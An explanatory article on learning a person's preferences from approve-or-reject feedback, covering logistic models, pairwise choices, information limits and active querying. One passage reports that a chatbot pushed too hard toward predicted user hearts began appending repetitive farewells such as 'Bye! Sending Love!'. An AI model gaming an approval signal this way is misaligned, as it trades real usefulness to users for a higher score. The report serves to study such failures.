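# Learning what a person wants from approve-or-reject feedback, and using it to generate content

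## What an approve-or-reject answer tells a learner

Learning from approve-or-reject feedback is a branch of preference learning, a part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. A system shows a person one item at a time, records each yes or no as an approval bit, and fits a model that predicts the person's next answer. Developers use such models to select or improve new content, such as articles, pictures, music and chatbot replies. People can give approval bits quickly and without training, but each one leaves out a lot.

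Suppose a program drafts articles for a single reader. It sends her a long piece on local housing, and she rejects it. It sends a shorter one on the same subject, and she approves it. After each answer, the program refits a model of her taste. For the third article, it writes twenty drafts, uses the model to estimate her chance of approving each one, and sends the draft with the highest estimate.

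The generator writes the drafts, and the learned model, a preference simulator, gives the probability that this particular reader would approve each one. A steering rule then uses those probabilities to choose an action, here sending the draft with the highest probability. It helps to keep the simulator and the rule separate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes chatbot deployment the same way, with one model estimating whether a reply is acceptable and a separate policy choosing whether to show it, refuse, regenerate it or escalate. If a publisher decides that bad articles have become more harmful, it can raise the required chance of approval from 60% to 90% without changing the simulator, because the reader's taste has not changed. If a developer instead accounts for that harm in training, by penalising one kind of error more heavily, the model's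 output no longer estimates the reader's chance of approving.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) formalises this loop for writing and coding assistants. The assistant proposes a revision, the user accepts or rejects it, and the assistant updates its beliefs about the user before proposing again. Each proposal is meant both to help the user and to learn about them, and the best proposal for one purpose may be a poor one for the other.

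### The logistic model

The standard model of an approval bit is

P(approve x) = σ(u(x) − τ).

Here x is the item, and its appeal u(x) is a number for how much the person likes it. The threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) is the appeal at which the person is equally likely to approve and to reject. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the gap u(x) − τ into the probability of approval. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%; a gap of −2 gives 12%. Extra appeal therefore raises the probability of approval most near the threshold and very little far from it. The model uses probabilities because a reader may answer differently about the same article on different days.

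A simple simulator models u, which nobody observes directly, as a weighted sum of features such as length, subject and tone. The program looks for the weights and the threshold that make the recorded answers most probable. A common method adjusts the weights after every answer, in proportion to the difference between the answer (1 for approve, 0 for reject) and the predicted probability of approval. If the simulator predicted 95%, an approval gives a difference of 0.05 and barely changes the weights, while a rejection gives −0.95 and changes them much more. Similarly, in information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries one bit only when both outcomes are equally likely, and at 95% it carries 0.29 bits on average. The number of answers needed for a usable simulator depends on how complicated the reader's taste is.

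The threshold can look like a mere fitting constant, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it a psychological meaning. They treat a person who rewards or punishes a robot as someone making a comparison. To reward is to choose what the robot did; to punish is to choose what the person had expected it to do. If r is the value of a behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, then

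P(reward) = e^(β·r(done)) / (e^(β·r(done)) + e^(β·r(expected))).

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives σ(β·r(done) − β·r(expected)). This is the approval model again, with the threshold τ equal to β times the value of what the person expected. The threshold therefore changes whenever the person's expectations change.

### What the answer leaves out

An approval does not show how strongly the reader liked the article. She may have forwarded it to friends or merely put up with it. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies the strict version of the model, in which a party always accepts when a score reaches a threshold and always rejects when it falls short. In one example, a customer tolerates a chatbot that refuses up to 10% of harmless requests. The customer gives the same answer, a rejection, to a chatbot that refuses 12% and one that refuses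 15%. Adding a constant to all of a party's scores and to its threshold, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the answers, so the raw size of a shortfall has no meaning of its own.

In the logistic model, adding 5 to every appeal and to the threshold still changes nothing, but doubling everything doubles the gaps, so a 73% chance of approval becomes 88%. If a reader's answers vary, many of them together can therefore reveal something about how strong her preferences are, but only relative to how inconsistent she is. This is a weak substitute for asking her, because a 95% approval rate can come from great enthusiasm or from a mild liking that she holds very steadily.

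An approve-or-reject answer also doesn't give the reason for it. If the rejected housing article was also long and sarcastic, the learner lowers its estimates for housing, length and sarcasm alike. The problem arises even with expert graders. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues had nine practitioners give thumbs up or down to a language model's lists of the people and companies named in tweets. One participant did not want any name that came from a hashtag. Another wanted the name without the hash symbol. Both would reject "#Nike", but only the second would accept "Nike" taken from that hashtag. The software produced the same automatic check for both, and it matched only the second participant's grades. Four of the nine asked to grade each criterion separately.

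Feedback about features avoids the ambiguity. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of feedback, which it calls descriptive feedback, with ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections in ten simulated control tasks. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in one task. However, the feedback was synthetic. The descriptive labels were averages of the true reward over groups of similar situations, so they were more accurate than any remark a reader could make about tone.

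Sometimes the cause is not in the content at all. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu and colleagues add this to the logistic model:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]).

ΔV is the gain in value over the current version, d is the size of the change, g converts that size into effort, ρ is the weight the user puts on effort, and κ is the user's decisiveness. A larger change therefore needs a larger gain in value to be approved. A simulator without the effort term will treat the rejection of a good but large revision as evidence of dislike. Zhu and colleagues chose the form of the effort term themselves, with some support from research on status-quo bias, and tested their planner only on simulated users.

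Moods and alternatives also move the threshold. Pronk and Denissen (2020), in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, asked single people aged 18 to 30 to accept or reject dating photos one after another. Across three studies, the chance of acceptance fell by an average of 27% from the first photo to the last. In the first study, the photos came in random order, so the later ones were no worse on average and the participants must have changed. They also became less satisfied with the pictures as they went on, so u may have fallen across the board instead of τ rising. These two changes produce identical answers in the model, and no amount of approval data can separate them.

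Over shorter stretches the effect can reverse. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) showed sixteen students thirty faces, ten times each, and asked whether each face was attractive. The students were more likely to answer yes when the previous face had been an attractive one. In a second experiment the effect was about half as large when one of the two consecutive faces was upside down, which suggests that part of it is perceptual and part is a habit of repeating the last answer. These were small groups of students making very quick judgements, and a reader of whole articles may behave differently. Still, if a system treats successive answers as independent, its designers ought to check that assumption.

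Expectations matter most when the generator is improving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog that had behaved badly, passably or well in its first two episodes. The workers' later feedback tended to be positive if the earlier behaviour had been bad, and negative otherwise. This is much what Jeon and colleagues' model would predict, because it includes a comparison with expectations. Similarly, a reader may approve a passable draft in January and reject an equally good one in June because the articles in between were better. Her approval rate, the share of articles shown to her that she approves, could therefore stay flat while the writing improved.

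Even the features a person judges by may change. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted giving a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) cites this drift as a reason to infer criteria from examples instead of asking for them in advance. If a person's old and new answers follow different standards, a preference simulator refitted with equal weight on both will match neither standard.

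Finally, an item the reader never saw has no label, which is different from a rejection. If the program has never sent her an article on gardening, the simulator will still return a probability for one, extrapolated from the features it shares with articles she has judged. The steering rule can make this gap permanent. Suppose she rejected two long articles because both were dull. The weight on length falls, the rule stops choosing long drafts, and she never gets the chance to correct the mistake.

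Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an assistant learns most about how much a user cares about effort from a proposal the user will probably reject. In the example they plot, acceptance and rejection are equally likely at a distance of 2 from the current version. By their formula, the most informative proposal is near a distance of 3, where the user would accept about one time in six. A program that sends only proposals that are likely to be accepted will miss these. Their result concerns a single parameter, but the general worry about seeking approval while trying to learn also applies to the article writer.

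### Silence, hearts and clicks

A reader who opens an article and presses nothing has not rejected it. Many systems record her silence as a rejection anyway, because they have so little else. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a model that Meta trained to predict whether users of its chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users did so on about 0.1% of messages. Every reply with a heart got the label 1 and every other reply the label 0. If only people who like a reply give it a heart, then

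P(heart) = P(likes the reply) × P(presses the heart, given that they like it).

A model that learns the product on the left cannot separate the two factors. A delighted user who never presses anything produces the same 0 as an annoyed one. The second factor varied a good deal. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The model therefore learned when people press hearts as well as what they like. When the developers pushed the chatbot too hard towards high scores, the chatbot began adding repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

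Han and colleagues also raised the share of hearts in the training data from one in a thousand to 10%, because a model learns slowly when positive cases are so rare. In a logistic model, this multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111, which is the same as lowering τ by 4.7. The ranking of replies stays the same, but a score of 50% then means a little under a 1% chance of a heart, so anyone who reads the scores as approval probabilities will greatly overestimate how pleased people are.

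Silence can still be evidence. Jeon and colleagues model a person with a hand on a robot's off switch as choosing between pressing it and doing nothing, so doing nothing mildly endorses what the robot was about to do. This interpretation only works if the person is watching and could have acted. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) finds that whether someone answers, apart from what they answer, helps a classifier when the chance of an answer is not close to zero or one and varies with the quantity the classifier is trying to learn. By that standard, one silence from a population that responds to one message in a thousand is almost no evidence, while silence from a reader who normally answers every article would be stronger evidence.

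Explicit approval, a deliberate answer about the item, also differs from implicit signals, which are things people do for their own reasons and from which a system infers that they were pleased. Clicking, continuing a conversation and coming back the next day are all implicit signals. A click usually comes before the reading, so at best it shows approval of the headline. This matters for companies such as Nextdoor and Facebook, which have worked with clicks. Hearts fall in between. Han and colleagues class them as implicit, although users press them on purpose.

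They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, among other things, but these are still correlations. People who take to chatbots may be more inclined both to press hearts and to return.

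### Choosing between two items

Much preference data comes from another kind of question, in which the person sees two items and picks one. This pairwise choice is also a single bit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine the usual model of it, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing item A over item B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. In terms of appeal and threshold, the difference is

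(u(A) − τ) − (u(B) − τ) = u(A) − u(B).

The threshold cancels, so two readers can make the same choices while wanting opposite things. In the table below, τ is zero for both readers.

| | u(A) | u(B) | Approves A | Approves B | Picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 4 | 3 | 98% | 95% | 73% |
| Second reader | −3 | −4 | 5% | 2% | 73% |

The first reader would welcome either article and the second wants neither, yet their pairwise choices are statistically indistinguishable because, as Pukdee and colleagues note, adding a constant to every score leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A steering rule built on scores learned from pairwise choices can therefore pick the best of twenty drafts, but it cannot determine whether any of them is worth sending.

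Comparisons have the same problem with unshown items. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and data are unlimited, the fitted model recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs compared in the data. The guarantee does not extend to other pairs.

A forced choice also hides whether a person is indifferent or conflicted. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate indifference with a choice between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, and conflict with a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. In their simulations, letting people report that they could not decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. They also point out that a judgement about one case may depend on what happens in others. Their examples concern fairness,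 but the same problem arises for an editor who wants a varied front page, a preference that neither a comparison nor an approval of a single article would capture.

Pairwise data don't show a reader's threshold for approval, but they are somewhat less affected by her moods. If she is irritable on Monday and rejects everything, those rejections are misleading, but her choice between two of Monday's articles may still be sound. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for data in which each context, such as a prompt given to a chatbot, comes with several responses, each with a numerical reward. It assumes that the average reward is the sum of a part that depends on the response, which the model can learn, and an arbitrary nuisance term that depends only on the context. The pointwise method fits the rewards themselves, while the pairwise method fits the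 differences between rewards in the same context, which cancels the nuisance term.

For a finite list of candidate models, Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods, and only the pointwise bound includes error caused by the nuisance. They also construct a case in which, as the number of contexts grows, the pairwise method almost surely finds the best response while the pointwise method keeps choosing badly. For linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better, because taking differences can raise the variance of the estimate.

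One of their examples shows why. Let the feature of a response be 1 + A, where A is usually 0 and occasionally 1, and let the reward be an unknown weight times that feature, plus noise. Each reward gives some information about the weight, but the difference between two rewards does so only if the responses have different values of A. If A equals 1 in 1% of responses, the difference is pure noise for about 98 pairs in 100.

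Their experiments show the same pattern. In synthetic data without a nuisance term, the pointwise method made better decisions in every instance where the responses had some variety. As the nuisance grew, the pairwise method became the better one. On real chatbot prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models (learned models that score outputs), the pairwise method did better once there were at least 64 scored responses per prompt. Few readers will ever grade that many versions of one article. At 512 responses, the pairwise method cut the loss from choosing a worse response by between 10% and 24%, depending on the reward model.

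These theorems concern numerical rewards, which carry more information than a yes or a no, and Lee and colleagues leave the logistic version with Bradley–Terry choices as an open question. The results may still bear on approve-or-reject answers, because a threshold that shifts from day to day acts much like the nuisance term in the theorems. Comparing drafts from the same day cancels the threshold, which helps in ranking them. But a program needs to know the threshold to decide whether to send any of them, so one that learns mainly from comparisons will still need some plain approvals and rejections to estimate it.

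## How many answers it takes to learn a simple taste

Counting gives a lower limit on the number of answers a program needs. Suppose the reader's taste is one of a million equally likely possibilities, and she always answers in line with it. The program should each time show her an article that fits half of the remaining tastes, because either answer then rules out half of them. Ten such answers cut the million to about a thousand, and twenty cut it to one. Nineteen are too few, because they can form only 524,288 different yes-or-no sequences, fewer than the number of possible tastes.

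Real readers make mistakes, and most articles don't split the possibilities evenly. Entropy measures what both problems cost. The entropy of a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and its unit is the bit. A million equally likely tastes have an entropy of log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. An answer that is yes with probability p has an entropy of

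H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes predictable. If the reader makes no mistakes, H(p) is also the average amount of uncertainty about her taste that one answer removes.

Now suppose she presses the wrong button one time in ten, at random. The answer to an evenly split question still has an entropy of 1 bit, but H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of that come from her mistakes, so each answer gives 0.53 bits about her taste. Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives about 38 answers, nearly twice as many as before.

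A low approval rate raises the minimum even more than that. If she approves 2% of what the program shows her, each answer carries at most H(0.02) = 0.14 bits, because the program could nearly always have guessed it. The minimum rises to about 141 answers even if she never slips. If she also slips on one answer in ten, she presses approve about 11.6 times in every hundred, and only 1.8 of those are intended. Each answer then carries 0.049 bits, and the minimum passes 400. A better starting guess, for instance from other people's answers, would lower all these minimums.

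### Learning the weights

A list of a million tastes is artificial. In the logistic model, the program has to learn the weight on each of d features to within some margin. Let t be the gap between an article's appeal and her threshold, so that her chance of approving it is p = σ(t). If y is her answer, 1 for approve and 0 for reject, the logarithm of the probability of that answer is

y·t − log(1 + e^t).

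Its slope in t is y − p, the difference between the answer and the prediction. The slope equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average square is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Statisticians call this the Fisher information of the answer. The more information a set of answers contains, the more precisely we can estimate t. One answer contributes 0.25 when the chance of approval is 50%, and 0.0196 when it is 2%.

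For the weight on a single feature, the slope is multiplied by x, the feature's value in the article, so the information becomes x²·p(1 − p). Suppose the features vary independently, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then x² averages 1, and n answers give a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 100/(p(1 − p)) answers, which is 400 at a 50% approval rate and about 5,100 at 2%. At one article a day, collecting them would take about 13 months at the 50% rate and 14 years at the 2% rate. The formula treats her chance of approval as roughly the same for every article, so it is only a rough guide for a reader with very strong tastes.

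A standard error of 0.1 is just small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.2 from zero with about 95% confidence. If the weight on sarcasm is 0.2, one standard deviation more sarcasm raises a 50% chance of approval to 55%. When the approval rate is low, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of approvals, and the 5,100 answers include only about 102. A reader who approves 98% of what she sees needs just as many answers, because her rejections are equally rare.

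Each answer gives information about every weight, so 400 answers can estimate twenty weights as precisely as one. But the errors in the weights add up when the program sums the weighted features to predict her answer. With 20 features, the typical error in an article's appeal is 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, enough to turn a true 50% chance into a predicted 61%. With 100 features it is 1.0, enough to turn 50% into 73%. The number of answers needed to keep the error the same grows in proportion to the number of features. To keep it at 0.45 with 100 features, the program needs 2,000 answers at a 50% approval rate and about 25,500 at 2%.

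### Random articles and chosen articles

These estimates assume that articles arrive at random, which researchers call passive learning. In active querying, the program chooses each article based on what it expects to learn from the answer. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard illustration, with a single feature and a strict cut-off. Suppose the reader approves every article up to a certain length and rejects every longer one, and that lengths range evenly from 0 to 10,000 words. An active learner first shows her a 5,000-word article. If she approves, it tries 7,500 words, and if she rejects, it tries 2,500. After seven answers, it has narrowed her limit to a range of about 78 words, less than 1% of the original range.

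If a passive learner shows her 100 random articles, the longest one she approves will typically be about 100 words below her limit, and the shortest one she rejects will be about 100 words above it. In general, if ε is the share of articles the program may still get wrong, passive learning takes on the order of 1/ε answers, while active querying takes on the order of log(1/ε).

In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, Balcan and Long (2012) proved a similar result for linear tastes with d features. To reach an error rate of ε, passive learning needs on the order of d/ε answers, while their active method needs on the order of d·log(1/ε). With 20 features, and ignoring constant factors, reaching 1% error takes about 2,000 answers with passive learning and 133 with the active method. Reaching 0.1% error takes about 20,000 with passive learning and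 200 with the active method.

Balcan and Long's method works in rounds. Each round, it asks only about items in a band around the boundary that its current weights draw between approval and rejection, then refits the weights and narrows the band. A passive learner wastes most of its questions once its weights are roughly right, because a random article usually falls well to one side of the boundary, where the answer is predictable. Balcan and Long show that a passive learner would still reach its target if, after forming a preliminary guess, it trained only on the borderline cases.

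These savings depend on favourable conditions. The reader must answer without error, although Balcan and Long also obtain gains under some mild kinds of noise. The features must follow a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve. The boundary must also pass through the origin, which means that an average article sits on her threshold. With bell-curve features, such a reader approves half of all articles, so the theorem does not cover a reader who approves 2%.

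### When choosing the articles does not help

The program can halve the possibilities only by showing an article that fits half of the remaining tastes, and there may be no such article. Suppose the reader likes exactly one of 50 subjects, each equally likely, and every question is about a single subject. A rejection then eliminates only that subject, so the order of the questions doesn't matter, and the program will need about 25 questions on average.

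Active querying can still reduce the number of answers needed later, once the program has found the subject and is learning what she likes within it. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, when answers contain no errors, any passive method can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer answers for every nontrivial target. The proof covers a broad range of models, including linear ones. However, the guarantee is asymptotic. It applies as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, and a reader may lose patience long before then.

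Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem. In the logistic model, a reader's answers are least reliable near her threshold, where a binary search concentrates its questions. If she approves a 5,100-word article 49% of the time, one rejection is almost no evidence of whether her limit is above or below 5,100 words. *Activized Learning* includes a similar case, in which the probability of one of the two answers changes steadily along a single feature and crosses 50% at the boundary. Passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε answers in this case, and no active method can improve on that order.

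With more features the loss can be larger. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) considers a person whose answers no available model can predict with an error rate below η, perhaps because she is inconsistent or because her taste isn't linear. For some such people, any active method must ask on the order of d·η²/ε² questions to come within ε of that best rate, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, a best possible error rate of 10% and a margin of 1%, this is 2,000 questions, compared with 133 under the error-free theory. Halving the margin raises it to 8,000. Passive learning requires more by a factor of 1/η, or 20,000 questions at the 1% margin, so choosing the questions still reduces the number by 90%.

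Hanneke later proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, that this kind of reduction is possible for every class of models. The leading term in the number of answers is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best achievable error rate. This is compatible with the single-feature case, where an active method may reduce the number of answers by a fixed fraction without changing how fast the number grows. Active querying therefore reduces the number of answers needed from an inconsistent reader, but the reduction shrinks as she becomes less consistent.

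An active learner that always asks about the article whose answer it is least sure of can even do harm, because it may keep returning to articles on which the reader herself is undecided. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) avoids this by letting the learned model decline to predict on items where the true answer is close to a coin toss, which restores the exponential savings. That suits a program that writes twenty drafts and sends one, since it can drop the doubtful drafts without deciding whether the reader would approve them.

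Another remedy is to ask about items on which plausible models disagree, rather than items on which each model is unsure. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that learns from people which words have positive connotations. The system samples models that are plausible given the answers so far. For each word, it measures the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. A neutral word such as "table" scores low because every model predicts an uncertain answer. In simulations based on people's word scores, the system needed about 1,300 labels to reach 75% accuracy when it chose words this way, and more than 2,000 when it chose them at random.

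Other practical results are weaker. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active querying improved on random sampling by only 1–4% when labels were scarce. Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of labelled examples, and semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%. Active querying still improved results further when added to strong versions of both. A program with few answers from its reader should probably first make better use of the thousands of articles she has not judged.

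The benefit of active querying also depends on how many answers the person gives. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compares active and passive orders for showing a person a detector's mistakes. Across 15 categories of object, the average improvements from the two orders differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. The paper attributes this to sessions long enough to use up the mistakes in either order. For metal nuts, active querying reached the same maximum in 4 rounds instead of 9. The paper also retracts an earlier comparison, based on a single random run, that had found passive ordering better in 9 of 11 categories, which suggests that small experiments on active querying can easily mislead.

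A program can get some of the benefit without reacting to answers. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for working out in advance how often to ask each question so that the answers cover all the features. In one of its examples, only one question in a long list involves a certain feature. If gardening appears in one article out of a thousand, a thousand random articles will yield about one answer on gardening, and the program will know almost nothing about that weight. A planned schedule would ask about gardening much more often.

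### Writing an article as a question

There may be no existing article that would reveal much about a reader's taste when they approve or reject it, but a generator can write one. If earlier answers show that the reader likes articles about housing but leave it unclear whether they like sarcasm, the generator can write a very sarcastic article about housing that is otherwise ordinary.

This is especially useful when approvals are rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear tastes over bell-curve features, where the boundary may lie anywhere and the answers need not fit any linear rule perfectly. Its algorithm may ask about any item it can describe, and it comes within a constant factor of the best achievable error. Apart from slowly growing factors, the number of questions is of order

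min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε),

where p is now the share of the rarer answer and "polylog" means a power of the logarithm. The 1/p is roughly the cost of finding a first item that the reader approves, or about 50 questions at a 2% approval rate. (If approvals are rarer than the permitted error, the program can simply predict rejection every time.) After that, her low approval rate adds little, because the algorithm can keep making items close to the one she liked.

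*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) gives a rule for choosing which items to generate when a person picks her favourite from a small set. The program holds a probability distribution over her possible weights and always asks the question that is expected to reduce the distribution's entropy the most. This rule, called entropy pursuit, looks only one question ahead, but Pallone and colleagues prove that it is not short-sighted. Each question can remove at most C bits, where C is the capacity of the person's answers as a noisy channel, so after K questions the entropy is at least its starting value minus K·C. Entropy pursuit meets this limit exactly if the program can always construct an ideal question.

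With two items and a person whose error rate is the same whichever answer is correct, the ideal question is one where the program assigns both answers equal probability. If the person errs one time in ten, C is 1 − H(0.1), the same 0.53 bits used in the count of 38 answers. A generator can therefore get close to that count in cases where a fixed stock of articles could not.

The theorem requires that the person's weights and the items determine her intended answer, that her errors depend only on which answer she intended, and that the program can vary the items in every direction of the feature space. When she errs more often on one answer than on the other, the ideal question may need to split the program's beliefs unevenly, such as two to one, and those beliefs may not allow it. For example, if they form a bell curve centred on zero, every comparison of two items splits them evenly. The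 entropy then still falls steadily if items can be constructed freely, but more slowly.

The condition on errors is the one most likely to fail. In the logistic model, errors depend on how close an item is to the threshold, so an even split can have two causes. Half of the plausible tastes may clearly predict approval of the sarcastic housing article while the other half clearly predict rejection, or all of them may predict that the person is nearly indifferent to it. The program learns much only in the first case. A generator working with real people therefore needs something like Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' test for disagreement as well as an even split.

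The theorem also concerns choices, not approvals. Approving an article is equivalent to choosing it over an imaginary one exactly at the threshold, but the generator controls only the real article, so it has less freedom. Pallone and colleagues' simulations used 13,108 existing physics papers and did not construct items either. In them, entropy pursuit predicted simulated readers' choices about as well as a rule that directly minimised wrong predictions, and it needed much less computation.

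Language models make it practical to invent questions. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 write eight yes-or-no questions at a time for a shopper who wanted one of ten products. Their program estimated the answer to each question for each product, then asked the question it expected to reduce entropy the most. Over 150 tasks, it did better after three questions than two ordinary ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four. Identifying one of ten products takes only 3.3 bits, so there was little left to learn by then. GPT-4 also simulated the shoppers, who had a definite target and would presumably answer more questions than most people would.

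### What the questions cost the reader

A reader has an even chance of rejecting an evenly split question, so a program that asks only such questions will disappoint her half the time when she came for articles she would like. Mukherjee and colleagues say that systems that learn from people while serving them are usually hard to deploy, because too much exploration may harm the user's experience.

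The information formula gives a rough estimate of the number of rejections. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 100/(p(1 − p)) answers, and a fraction 1 − p of them are rejections, so the person rejects about 100/p items.

| Chance of approval | Information per answer | Answers needed | Rejections among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 5,102 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 625 | 125 |
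| 95% | 0.0475 | 2,105 | 105 |

Learning takes the fewest answers when each item has a 50% chance of approval, but a higher chance means fewer rejections. Raising the chance from 50% to 80% adds 225 answers and spares the reader 75 rejections, which many people would consider a good trade. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 1,480 answers and spares the reader only 20 more rejections.

These figures apply only if the articles remain as varied as before. If the program reaches 80% by sending small variations on articles she has already approved, their features will vary less. Halving the spread of the features cuts the information per answer to a quarter, so the program would need 2,500 answers instead of 625. To avoid this, it would have to find varied articles that she will probably like.

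Zhu and colleagues showed that the best article to ask a reader about is sometimes one she will probably reject. Information about a weight grows with the square of the feature's value, so her answer on an extreme article can be more informative than her answer on a moderate one, even though it is easier to predict. A program can reasonably show her such an article now and then, but if it does so every morning, she may stop opening the articles.

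### Attention

A reader who skims also gives poor answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a person who compares two items with limited attention. The probability of choosing one of them is

q = σ(η + β·Δ),

where Δ is the difference in value she would see if she considered both items carefully, β is how much of it gets through to her answer, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer text. (This η has nothing to do with the error rate above.) If η and β are known, the information that one answer gives about Δ is β²·q(1 − q). At full attention, β = 1, this is the familiar p(1 − p). At half attention it is a quarter of that, so 400 half-attentive answers are worth about 100 attentive ones.

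Xing also derives a minimum number of answers for deciding which of two items is better. Suppose the true difference is 1, enough for a fully attentive person to choose the better item 73% of the time, and the program may be wrong in at most 5% of cases. By Xing's formula, the program needs at least 4 answers if the person is fully attentive and at least 325 at a tenth of full attention. For small differences, the minimum grows as 1/(β²Δ²), where β is the person's attention and Δ is the true difference.

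If β is zero and there is no default tendency, the answer is a fair coin toss, with a full bit of entropy but no information about value. A program that looks for even splits cannot distinguish this from a real balance between two good items, so it may keep selecting the articles that the reader does not examine. More of the same answers would not help, because they depend only on the sum η + β·Δ, and many combinations of the three give the same sum. Xing's model concerns comparisons, but an approval has the same form if Δ is the gap between an article's appeal and the threshold. An article with a hidden factual error might get a 50% approval rate because the reader is undecided about it, or because she catches the error only when she reads closely.

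Xing found suggestive evidence in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. If each chatbot had a single score, the margins by which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would cancel out. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation did not cancel, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Attention that varies from pair to pair would have this effect, and the excess was largest for coding questions, which are hard to check. But Xing acknowledges that mixing votes from many people and prompts can also have this effect.

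If attention is the problem, choosing better questions will not solve it. A program might gain more by sending fewer articles and asking the reader to judge only those she has finished.

### Asking for more than one bit

A question can also collect more information than a single label. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared plain labels with two alternatives. In one, the person picks the most positive or the most negative word from a set and labels it. In the other, she ranks the whole set and marks where the positive words end, which also labels every word. The table gives their results for sets of four words. The last column is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

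| Question | Possible answers | Most bits it can carry | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs about 85% fewer questions than labelling, but only about 42% less time. Picking one word takes more than twice as many questions as ranking but finishes slightly sooner. That small difference is weak evidence that picking is faster, because Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' estimates of bits per second are higher for ranking at every set size. Larger sets don't always help. When people picked a single word, the estimated rate was highest with three words to choose from, and simulated learning took longer with ten. With the most efficient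 kind of question, the method cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed real people, but they counted questions using simulated annotators whose answers followed crowdsourced word scores. After excluding inattentive participants, they had times for 83 people on picking and 63 on ranking. The sets had two to eight words, so the time for a single label appears to be an extrapolation. Nobody in the study ranked words for 55 minutes, and a tired person would probably slow down or pay less attention.

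The comparison would change if she were judging articles instead of words, because reading a word takes a moment and reading an article may take three minutes. Reading four articles would take twelve minutes. Picking one of them and labelling it would yield at most 3 bits, while approving or rejecting each of the four would yield up to 4. Ranking all four and marking the line between those she approves and those she rejects would add only seconds and could yield up to 6.9 bits. When reading takes most of the time, a program should ask for as much as it can about the articles she has already read.

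## Picking an approved item from generated candidates

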